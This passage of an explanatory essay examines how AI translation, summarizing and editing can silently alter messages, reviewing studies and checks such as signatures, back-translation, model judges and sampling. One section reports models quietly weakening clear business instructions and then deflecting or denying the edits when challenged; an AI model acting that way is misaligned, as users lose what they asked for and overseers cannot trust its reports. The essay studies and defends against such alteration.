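Here *P*(*x*) is the set of all texts that the task permits for *x*. For an ordinary relay, the set contains only *x*. For a translation of Alice's order, it contains more German sentences than anyone can list. Encryption and signatures protect the text before and after this step, but they can't show whether Alice or Bob permitted the changes made during it.

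### Which changes a task permits

Suppose Alice adds a friendly line to her message, so it reads: "I hope the move went well. Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March, but only if the inspection passes." Bob asks one model for a German translation and another for a one-line summary in English.

| Change | In the translation | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| "4,000" becomes "4.000" | Permitted, because German writes the number this way | Not permitted, because Bob might read it as four |
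| The line about the move disappears | Not permitted | Permitted |
| "Pay" becomes "Alice wants you to pay" | Not permitted | Permitted |
| The inspection disappears | Not permitted | Not permitted, because it decides whether Bob should pay |
| 4,000 becomes 4,900 | Not permitted | Not permitted |

Translators sometimes have to add information. In English, Alice would write "Pay" to a friend or a stranger, but German has a familiar form, "Zahle", and a formal one, "Zahlen Sie", so the translator has to guess how well she knows Bob. Other choices can weaken the condition for payment. Bob could still read "Zahle nach bestandener Inspektion" (roughly "Pay after the successful inspection") as a condition, but it sounds as if Alice expects the inspection to succeed.

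A summary leaves things out by design, so Bob can't treat every omission as an error. His request, "Summarize my inbox", doesn't specify what he considers important, and Alice had no part in it. Her own assistant may also have rewritten the message. Rafi and colleagues describe a cycle in which senders have a model expand a few points into a long email and recipients have another model shorten it. Alice's condition could then be lost in either rewrite, and perhaps neither she nor Bob reads the long version carefully.

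### Translations and news summaries

People who depend on a translation usually have little ability to check it. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Breena Taira and colleagues had volunteers judge 400 translations of hospital discharge instructions. The volunteers found that 82.5% kept the overall meaning, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation rendered "ibuprofen" as "anti-tank missile". A patient would notice that mistake but might miss a wrong dose that looked plausible. The study predates current language models, so its error rates are out of date.

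In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested whether tone survives translation by translating short English messages into German and back with a dedicated translation program. This changed 21% of the words, but automated readers could still recover 89% to 100% of signals such as politeness, hostility and distress. The experiment did not test whether amounts or conditions survived.

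In December 2024, Apple Intelligence summarized a group of BBC notifications with a false headline saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC's alerts, which had said no such thing, reached the phone intact, but the phone displayed the summary under the BBC's name. After the BBC complained, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It later brought them back as an option, with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning.

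The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied a related use, answering questions about the news, in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

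The assistants had to find and combine news reports, which leaves more room for error than shortening one text, and some of the problems concerned missing or misleading sources. The tests also date from mid-2025. The 45% figure therefore doesn't mean that a summarizer would distort nearly half of Bob's messages, but the tests do show that assistants can give readers confident accounts that misrepresent a broadcaster's reporting.

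### Damage over many edits

An assistant that looks after a document for weeks can damage it gradually. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested this in April 2026 with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that uses real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting and music notation.

A complex edit often has no single correct result to compare with, so the researchers used a *round trip*. The model carries out an edit and then, in a separate session, reverses it. In one task, it splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The score is therefore

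score = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the version that comes back, and sim measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, but changing it to 800 grams costs a lot.

Nineteen models each went through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives five models' scores as percentages, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

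| Model (tested for the April 2026 paper) | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three models, the best of the time, lost an average of 25%, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Documents often came through several round trips almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points in one, whereas at a constant rate the top three would have lost about 1.4% per edit. These large drops accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A user who found the first few edits sound might therefore stop checking just before a serious error.

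Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the best ones mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. If Alice's assistant kept a ledger of her payments, she would probably notice a missing month sooner than a 4,000-euro payment recorded as 4,900.

Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished with 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% on those of 10,000. In the researchers' simple setup, its score fell from 71.5% to 68.3% when it was given tools to edit files and run code. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled almost without loss.

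Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with little human checking between steps. Commercial systems can add checks and specialized tools that reduce the damage. The score also doesn't measure whether a user would be satisfied with the result.

Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the leading models of late 2026. They may well do better, since the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions were only 16 months apart. In July 2026, *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on documents in their original file formats and found that performance still fell substantially when a task required many dependent steps. The agents repeatedly lost track of the document's overall state or damaged its structure. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scores,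 so comparing them doesn't show how much models improved between April and July.

### What polishing removes

A message can keep all its facts and still lose information about the sender. Chen and Chen treat polishing as a channel between the sender's state, such as hostility or distress, and the reader's impression of it. They used messages that people had already rated for such qualities, had four small open models polish them, and trained a separate program to judge each quality from the text. They then calculated how much of each signal remained:

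retention = corr(reading of polished text, human rating) / corr(reading of original, human rating)

The correlation (corr) is higher when the program ranks the messages more like the human raters did. For hostility, which the study calls toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama 3.1 8B had polished them. Retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or about 42%.

The loss depended mainly on how much the model rewrote. Every 10% of the text changed cost about 9.7 percentage points of the hostility signal and 7.8 points of politeness, but less than one point of irony, empathy, sentiment or topic. The wording of the request also mattered:

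| Request | Qwen3 14B: text changed | Hostility signal kept | Llama 3.1 8B: text changed | Hostility signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, but preserve the tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

Asking a model to correct only grammar looks safe by this measure. In the earlier study by Abdulhai and colleagues, models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar corrections. The two findings may be compatible, because the studies used different models and kinds of text, and a rewrite can preserve hostility while changing an argument.

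Some of the loss might be reversible if readers learned to recognize anger in polished messages. To test this, Chen and Chen retrained their program on polished messages. It recovered 39% of the lost hostility signal and 54% of the lost politeness signal. The rest was harder to recover because polishing had made messages with very different tones nearly identical. Telling a language model that it was reading polished messages hardly helped.

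This can mislead anyone who has to pick out the most hostile messages. In one simulation, half the senders polished their messages with Llama. A program identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided, but only 6% of those who used Llama.

Whether an edit is unpermitted depends on what the sender wanted. Someone who asks a model to polish an angry message may be glad to lose the insult, and so may the recipient. But polishing becomes a problem when the tone matters. If the model changes Alice's blunt "but only if" to "ideally once", it weakens her condition when she may have asked only for polish.

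All the readers in this study were programs, and the polishers were small models working on isolated English messages. The largest losses came from Llama 3.1 8B, an old model, so the figures don't apply directly to the assistants most people use now.

People who review a draft may not restore their own tone either. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write workplace emails to an imaginary boss. For two of the three emails, participants could request an AI draft and edit it freely. One draft was direct, and the other was more apologetic and deferential. The final emails moved toward the draft's style, especially when that style clashed with the habits of the participant's own culture. The researchers chose drafts that contrasted strongly, so everyday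 drafts may have less influence. Participants approved the final text, but a boss would still have received a tone that came partly from the model.

### Opinions that shift in one direction

Editing can also change what a writer appears to believe. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models improved Twitter posts or turned one-sentence arguments into posts, on 13 topics including abortion and nuclear energy. They had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning, and the requests were as ordinary as "Improve the following post".

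The researchers scored every text from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favor). Five programs each converted the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared it with the average for texts people had labeled as for or against. The final score averaged the programs' results, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. The method matched the human labels for about 90% of the arguments and 87% of the posts.

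A model's bias on a topic is the average change in this score after editing. The main analysis left out rewrites that reversed a text's stance, because a user would probably reject them. Even in the remaining rewrites, Gemma 3 12B shifted the Twitter posts toward approval on five topics and toward disapproval on the sixth, atheism. Most of the other results were similar.

Some rewrites changed which side the text took, usually far more often in one direction than the other. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the study whose weights are not public.

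| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | Luna: against to in favor | Luna: in favor to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Sarcasm may explain some of these reversals. One writer mocked worries about cracking ice with the words "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model rewrote this as a sincere warning and a call for climate action.

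The scoring programs may also have made mistakes, since they agreed with people on only 82% of the posts about feminism. But if they had simply mistaken polished writing for approval, measured support for the death penalty should have risen too. A test with human readers would show how large the shifts look to them.

The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* notes that different models leaned in similar directions, for example toward marijuana legalization. Overlapping training data could explain this. A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). On atheism, the models expressed positive views but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. Asking a model what it thinks therefore isn't a reliable way to find its editing bias.

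### How a small shift can grow

One slightly altered post may matter little, but people respond to each other's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this by treating the AI as a function *f* that turns a person's opinion *x* into the opinion others see:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

The number *v* is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, and *m* determines how much of the original opinion survives. If *m* were 1, nothing would change. With *m* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.7, a stance of 0.4 appears as

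0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46

In each round, people combine their starting opinion with the opinions they see around them. Suppose everyone starts at 0.4 and gives that starting view a weight of 0.2. After the first round, they hold an opinion of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.448. The AI then shifts this new opinion as well, and the process continues until the group settles at a value that satisfies

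*x* = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (0.8*x* + 0.14)

The group's opinion ends up at about 0.53. Without the AI, it would have stayed at 0.4. This shift of 0.13 is more than twice the 0.06 by which the AI first moved each opinion. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

Amplification isn't inevitable. If people gave their starting view a weight of 0.6, the group would settle at about 0.435, a shift smaller than the original 0.06. In general, when everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift is the initial one multiplied by

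(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

where λ is the weight of the starting view.

The researchers also simulated AI editing on real social networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users, using editing patterns they had measured in Gemma. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's average initial effect. The users' connections were real, but their opinions and reactions were simulated, and those who used the AI accepted every edit. The result shows how a small bias could spread, but it doesn't show that AI editing has changed opinion on any real platform.

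### One instruction to Grok

A platform's instructions to the model can influence the direction of such a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the model Grok adds background to other people's posts. Using X's published instructions, they asked Grok to explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. Each run produced three claims, for a total of 1,170, and GPT-5.4 classified the stance of each claim.

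When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% disagreed. When a post opposed abortion, most agreed and 4% disagreed. After allowing for repeated runs on the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than one supporting abortion rights.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only the one containing the phrase "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" made a significant difference to the imbalance. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

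Grok's explanations don't alter the posts, so a reader can still see what the author wrote, but they can change how the reader interprets it. The test covered old posts on one subject, and it doesn't show that X wrote the guideline to favor either side. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, which suggests that an operator could introduce such a bias without noticing.

A label might at least warn readers, but EU law doesn't clearly require one for edited posts. The AI Act requires labels on AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that this requirement covers most ordinary posts polished with AI on a social network.

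### When a model overrides a clear instruction

In the experiments on polishing and opinion, the model had to interpret a vague request. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested models on clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated. The model could follow the instruction or suggest changes separately, but it failed if it weakened or altered the terms without saying so.

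Across 145 tasks in December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. In finance, the rate was 65.4% for the two Claude models together and 6.5% for the others. AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells its own AI models to businesses, so a replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be valuable.

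These results come closer than the others to deliberate change, but they don't establish an intent to deceive. AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides, and in 75.4% of cases they admitted substituting their own judgment. In another 20%, they deflected, denied the edit or kept their caveats. An admission under repeated questioning is weak evidence of why a model made a change, because the model may just be agreeing with the accusation. Even a deliberate change may have been meant to protect the user from a risky clause. The experiments on documents, tone and opinion offer even less evidence of intent, since they only compare the model's input with its output.

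Alice's assistant can write the payment order as she dictated it and suggest a later deadline in a separate note, which she can accept or reject. If it puts the new date straight into the order, she will discover the change only by comparing the draft with what she said.

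## Checking a changed text against its original

A translation or summary won't match the original byte for byte, but Bob can still check it against Alice's original if he has it. The strongest simple protection is to deliver both. Alice's app signs her text, and Bob's app checks the signature and shows her original next to the model's version. If the model's summary reads "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March" and leaves out the inspection, Bob can still see it in the original.

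Bob's app, not the model, has to display the original, because a model that controls the screen could show him a different text. The app also has to treat a missing original as an error, or the model could avoid the check by leaving the original out. If Alice's own assistant dropped the condition before her phone signed the order, the check won't catch it, because the original is already wrong.

Product manuals follow a similar principle without cryptography. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) explains that the EU's Machinery Directive distinguishes "Original instructions" from a "Translation of the original instructions", so a reader in doubt knows which version to consult.

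The original is less useful if Bob can't read English. He can compare the digits, but he can't tell whether the German sentence still makes the payment depend on the inspection. To check a summary against the original, Bob would have to read the full text, and he asked for the summary to avoid doing that.

Rafi and colleagues recommend linking each piece of a model's account to the sender's statement behind it. In their small pilot, exact figures sometimes disappeared, so that a result of 94.3% could become "high accuracy". With links, Bob could check a doubtful sentence without reading the whole email. But links start from what is in the summary, so they can't lead him to a condition it left out. When the model in the pilot processed the same interview ten times, it kept one stated limitation in only seven of the runs.

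### Signatures that permit some edits

Unlike an ordinary signature, a *redactable signature* stays valid when other people delete parts of the message, so they don't have to ask the signer for a new one. *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (2022) gives the example of a government that has to remove private information from a signed document before releasing it.

In a simple version, Alice's app divides the message into blocks *m*₁ to *m*ₙ. It hashes each block with a random number *r*ᵢ and signs the list of hashes:

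*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ∥ *m*ᵢ)

σ = Sign(*h*₁ ∥ *h*₂ ∥ … ∥ *h*ₙ)

To delete a block, the model removes *m*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ but leaves *h*ᵢ in place. Bob's app recomputes the other hashes and checks the signature on the full list. The random number stops Bob from working out a short deleted text by hashing likely guesses.

Suppose the first block is "I hope the move went well" and the second is the payment order with its condition. A summarizer can delete the greeting, but it can't turn 4,000 into 4,900. But if Alice's app had put the condition in its own block, the summarizer could delete that too, and "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March" would still carry a valid signature. The app therefore has to keep an order and its conditions in the same block. In this version, Bob can at least tell from the leftover hash that something is missing. Some other schemes hide the deletion, which protects privacy better but keeps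 Bob from noticing it.

*Sanitizable signatures* also allow replacements. According to *Redactable and Sanitizable Signature Schemes* (2023), the signer names a sanitizer, who may change permitted parts of the message. *Strong Privacy-Preserving Universally Composable AKA Protocol with Seamless Handover Support* (2024) describes the permission as a function ADM, which compares the new message *m*\* with the original *m* and returns 0 or 1. Alice could fix the payee, amount, date and condition, and let a translator rewrite only the greeting. In the basic form, the translator could write anything there, including "Ignore the condition below."

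Neither kind of signature can handle a paraphrase, because both work on blocks of text rather than meaning. To have the whole message translated, Alice would have to mark every word as changeable. A valid signature would then show that she authorized the translator, but not that the translation was right. Guan's signed receipts for permitted rewrites have the same limit. These signatures are more useful if the app stores the important details in fixed fields and lets the model rewrite only the prose around them.

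### Exact quotations and numbers

A program can check a quotation without understanding it. If a summarizer has to quote the words it relies on, the program can search for them in the signed original. It would reject "Pay 4,900 euros", which Alice never wrote, but it would accept "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March", because her sentence begins with those words. Requiring whole sentences prevents the summarizer from cutting a sentence short, but it could still leave out a condition in the next sentence.

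Quotations don't survive translation, but numbers and units mostly do. Oksanen tested a program that compared them in translated manuals for farm machinery. It caught every deliberately changed number and unit, and flagged only 0.8% of the unmodified texts. But it flagged 38% of harmless edits, including every change to a thousands separator. It would need a rule for German numbers before it could accept "4.000 Euro" as a translation of "4,000 euros". Even with that rule, it could not detect that the inspection was missing.

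### Translating back

People who can't read a translation often have a program translate it back. If the German version of Alice's message comes back as "Pay 4,900 euros", she knows that something went wrong, but not whether the error arose in the first translation or the second. The method helps the writer more than the reader, because Bob can't compare the back-translation with the original if he doesn't read English. Alice can't use it either if Bob's phone translated the message, because she never sees the German text.

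The second translation can also repair an error in the first, so that Alice sees a correct sentence while Bob has a wrong one. *AskQE* (2025) planted serious errors in translations and asked GPT-4 whether they were still recognizable after back-translation. About 87% of the omissions and 90% of the altered meanings were, so back-translation hid roughly one error in eight or ten.

Oksanen found that training the translator on similar documents can make this much worse. The study planted 5,332 errors in manuals in 24 languages. The six types of error included all three changes to Alice's order: a wrong number, a missing condition and a weakened obligation. The same small language model was tested on two tasks, translating the text back into English and comparing both versions to report differences. The table gives the share of planted errors that stayed visible in the translation back into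 English or that the checker reported.

| Planted error | Back-translation, untrained | Back-translation, trained on manuals | Direct checker, trained on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Removed "not" | 85% | 66% | 98% |
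| Removed condition | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 97% |

In one example, an English manual said that people "must" collect used oil, but the Estonian translation said "should". The trained model translated it back into English as "must", because such manuals usually use that word. Standard translation quality scores rose during the same training, so a company that watched only those scores would have thought the check was improving.

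The figures for back-translation show what a careful reader could have noticed, and real readers do less well. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give to a neighbor. Half of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With a back-translation, participants were right 71.6% of the time.

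A table of questions and answers raised this to 76.5%, although the difference from back-translation was not statistically significant. The table comes from *AskQE*'s method, in which a model writes questions about the original and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. For Alice's order, one question might be "When should Bob not pay?", which can be answered from the original but not from the shortened version. The missing answer points to the missing condition, provided that the model writes a question about it.

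Most groups in the study were better at recognizing good translations than bad ones. That is the less useful skill for preventing silent alteration.

### Scores and model judges

*Quality estimation* programs score a translation by comparing it with its source. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared such scores with back-translation in a study of 65 physicians, who had to decide whether to give patients Chinese translations of hospital discharge instructions. Scores led to better decisions overall when the researchers took the physicians' confidence into account, but back-translation exposed more of the errors that could seriously harm a patient. Of nine translations that bilingual physicians considered at least moderately risky, the program had labeled two as consistent with the source.

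One score for a whole text can hide a single wrong word, so newer programs are designed to mark individual errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports results from the 2025 round of an annual translation competition. On a scale where 100% means marking exactly the right characters, the best programs scored 9% to 13% and human annotators scored 47%. The human score is low partly because experts disagree about what counts as an error and where it begins and ends.

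An *entailment* check is narrower. It tests whether the new text must be true if the original is true. "Alice wants Bob to pay if the inspection passes" does not entail "Alice wants Bob to pay", so the shortened order should fail. A summary only has to follow from the original, because it may leave out the greeting, but a translation and its original should each entail the other. This logic should catch the change to Alice's order, but in practice a language model usually makes the judgment, and it may treat the inspection as implied and pass the shortened order.

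People can also ask a general-purpose model whether two texts say the same thing. Laban and colleagues tested this on pairs of documents from DELEGATE-52, their benchmark for repeated editing. They compared their own scores, which used different rules for each kind of document, with eight generic measures. These included counting changed characters, comparing numerical representations of meaning, and asking GPT-5.4 for a rating from 0 to 100.

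GPT-5.4 did best. On the harder pairs, where the two documents were of similar length, its ratings had a correlation of 0.474 with the researchers' scores. Squaring this gives the share of the variation that the ratings explained:

0.474² ≈ 0.22

Even the best generic measure explained less than 25% of the variation. On all pairs, including those where a large part of the document was obviously missing, the correlation was 0.634, which explains about 40%. Counting characters was often too strict about harmless rewording. The model judges tended to be too lenient, giving high ratings to documents that looked right but contained consequential errors. An example would be a ledger that lists one payment as 4,900 euros instead of 4,000.

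The comparison treats the researchers' scores as correct, though their rules may also have missed some errors. The documents were thousands of words long, so a judge might do better on a shorter text such as a payment order. Oksanen's trained checker suggests that short texts and a narrow task help, but a model can still miss errors that its training examples don't cover. The checker missed every change from "Nm", the unit for tightening a bolt, to "N", because its examples had not included that change.

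### When Bob has no original

Without Alice's text, a judge can only look for signs of manipulation in the version Bob received. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well models recognize "hidden intentions", such as covert advertising, political slant or invented authority. They prepared 4,000 questions and had models answer half of them with an obvious example of one of ten such behaviors. A judge then read each question and answer.

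When GPT-5.4 wasn't told which behavior to look for, it missed 27% of the manipulative answers and flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Telling it the behavior in advance reduced the misses to 18%. GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than the older GPT-4.1, which missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms.

These rates become a serious problem when manipulation is rare. The share of alarms that are correct is

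precision = *d* × *r* / (*d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the share of texts that are manipulative, *d* is the share of those that the judge detects, and *f* is its false alarm rate. Suppose Bob's company checks 10,000 messages, 100 of which contain manipulation. With GPT-5.4's rates, the judge finds 73 of them and raises 990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 is correct. If just one message in 10,000 were manipulative, the figure would be about one in 1,400.

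The researchers used obvious examples in single answers, so they expect detection to be harder in real conversations. They also studied attempts to influence the reader rather than altered messages. An altered message such as "Pay 4,900 euros on 3 March" contains no flattery, pressure or false authority, so a judge without the original would find nothing wrong with it.

### Why a second checker may repeat the first one's mistake

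If one model misses an altered text, a second might catch it. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same texts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the probability that both accept the same false claim:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' individual error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one checker misses 10% of altered messages and the other misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of altered messages get past both. If the weaker checker also misses everything the better one misses, 5% get past both, and adding the weaker checker catches no more alterations. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' answers. With ρ at that value, about 2.1% would get past both, four times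 the rate for independent errors.

Choosing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, mixed pairs had less correlated errors than same-family pairs (0.26 versus 0.36), but the two models in a mixed pair still accepted almost as many of the same false claims (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a second way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

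Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The ten judges, based on five small open models, had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, each choosing the better of two answers in 91% to 93% of cases. But they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the best of any panel in the main comparison, so diversity in a panel does not make up for inaccurate judges.

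*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accurate models share more of their errors, and so do models from the same developer. Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built only to choose among fixed answers, and found that both types often made mistakes in the same places.

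*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that developers may have used model judges to improve the translation systems those judges now score. If a judge accepted translations that left out conditions during that process, the system could have learned to omit them, and the judge would still approve the result.

Checks combine better when they work in different ways. Oksanen's number program is unaffected by fluent wording, and the trained model can detect a missing condition. Together they caught 97% of the planted errors other than removed conditions, compared with 90% for the model alone, but the number program added false alarms on harmless edits.

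### Human review

A bilingual person who knows the subject can judge whether a changed sentence still serves its purpose. The international standard for product instructions recommends such reviewers, and the 2025 competition's organizers call human evaluation indispensable. But a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers, and few people would hire a translator for every message.

Software can help reviewers find more errors in less time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites a study in which annotators corrected a model's list of errors instead of starting from scratch. They found errors they would otherwise have missed and needed up to 12% less time. But reviewers may start to trust the software too much. Oksanen warns that people could skim any text that the checker labels "Same meaning."

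False alarms also take up attention. When Oksanen reviewed 20 alerts on real Finnish translations, only one pointed to a genuine difference. Most of the others arose because Finnish expresses obligations and prohibitions differently from English.

### How many messages to check

Since people can't review everything, a company might check a random sample. If a share *r* of messages is altered, and the reviewer recognizes every alteration, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is

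*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For *r* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Share of messages altered | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

If a reviewer notices only half of the alterations, the first figure falls from 63% to 39%. If 100 checks find nothing, the true rate of alteration could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the rest of the traffic, which it may not if a model alters only certain kinds of messages.

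Random checks therefore work well for finding a translator that often makes mistakes, but poorly for finding one whose mistakes are rare and expensive. Suppose one message in 100 is a payment order, and the model alters one payment order in 100 and nothing else. It then alters one message in 10,000, so 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding an altered message. If the company checks 100 payment orders instead, the chance is 63%.

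When nobody knows in advance which messages matter, a risk score can help choose which ones to check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked English translations of Pali texts by how much of the original a back-translation lost. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would have found 67% of the major errors and missed the other third, whereas reviewing a random 20% would find about a fifth of them. The researchers had deliberately included many high-risk passages, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

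Even a well-designed audit usually comes after the message has had its effect. A company may learn from it that its translator is unreliable, but by then Bob has already sent the money. If the company samples 1% of its messages, Alice's order has a 99% chance of reaching Bob unchecked. For payments, medical instructions and other messages where one mistake could do serious harm, someone has to compare the amount, date and conditions in every message with the signed original before anyone acts on it.
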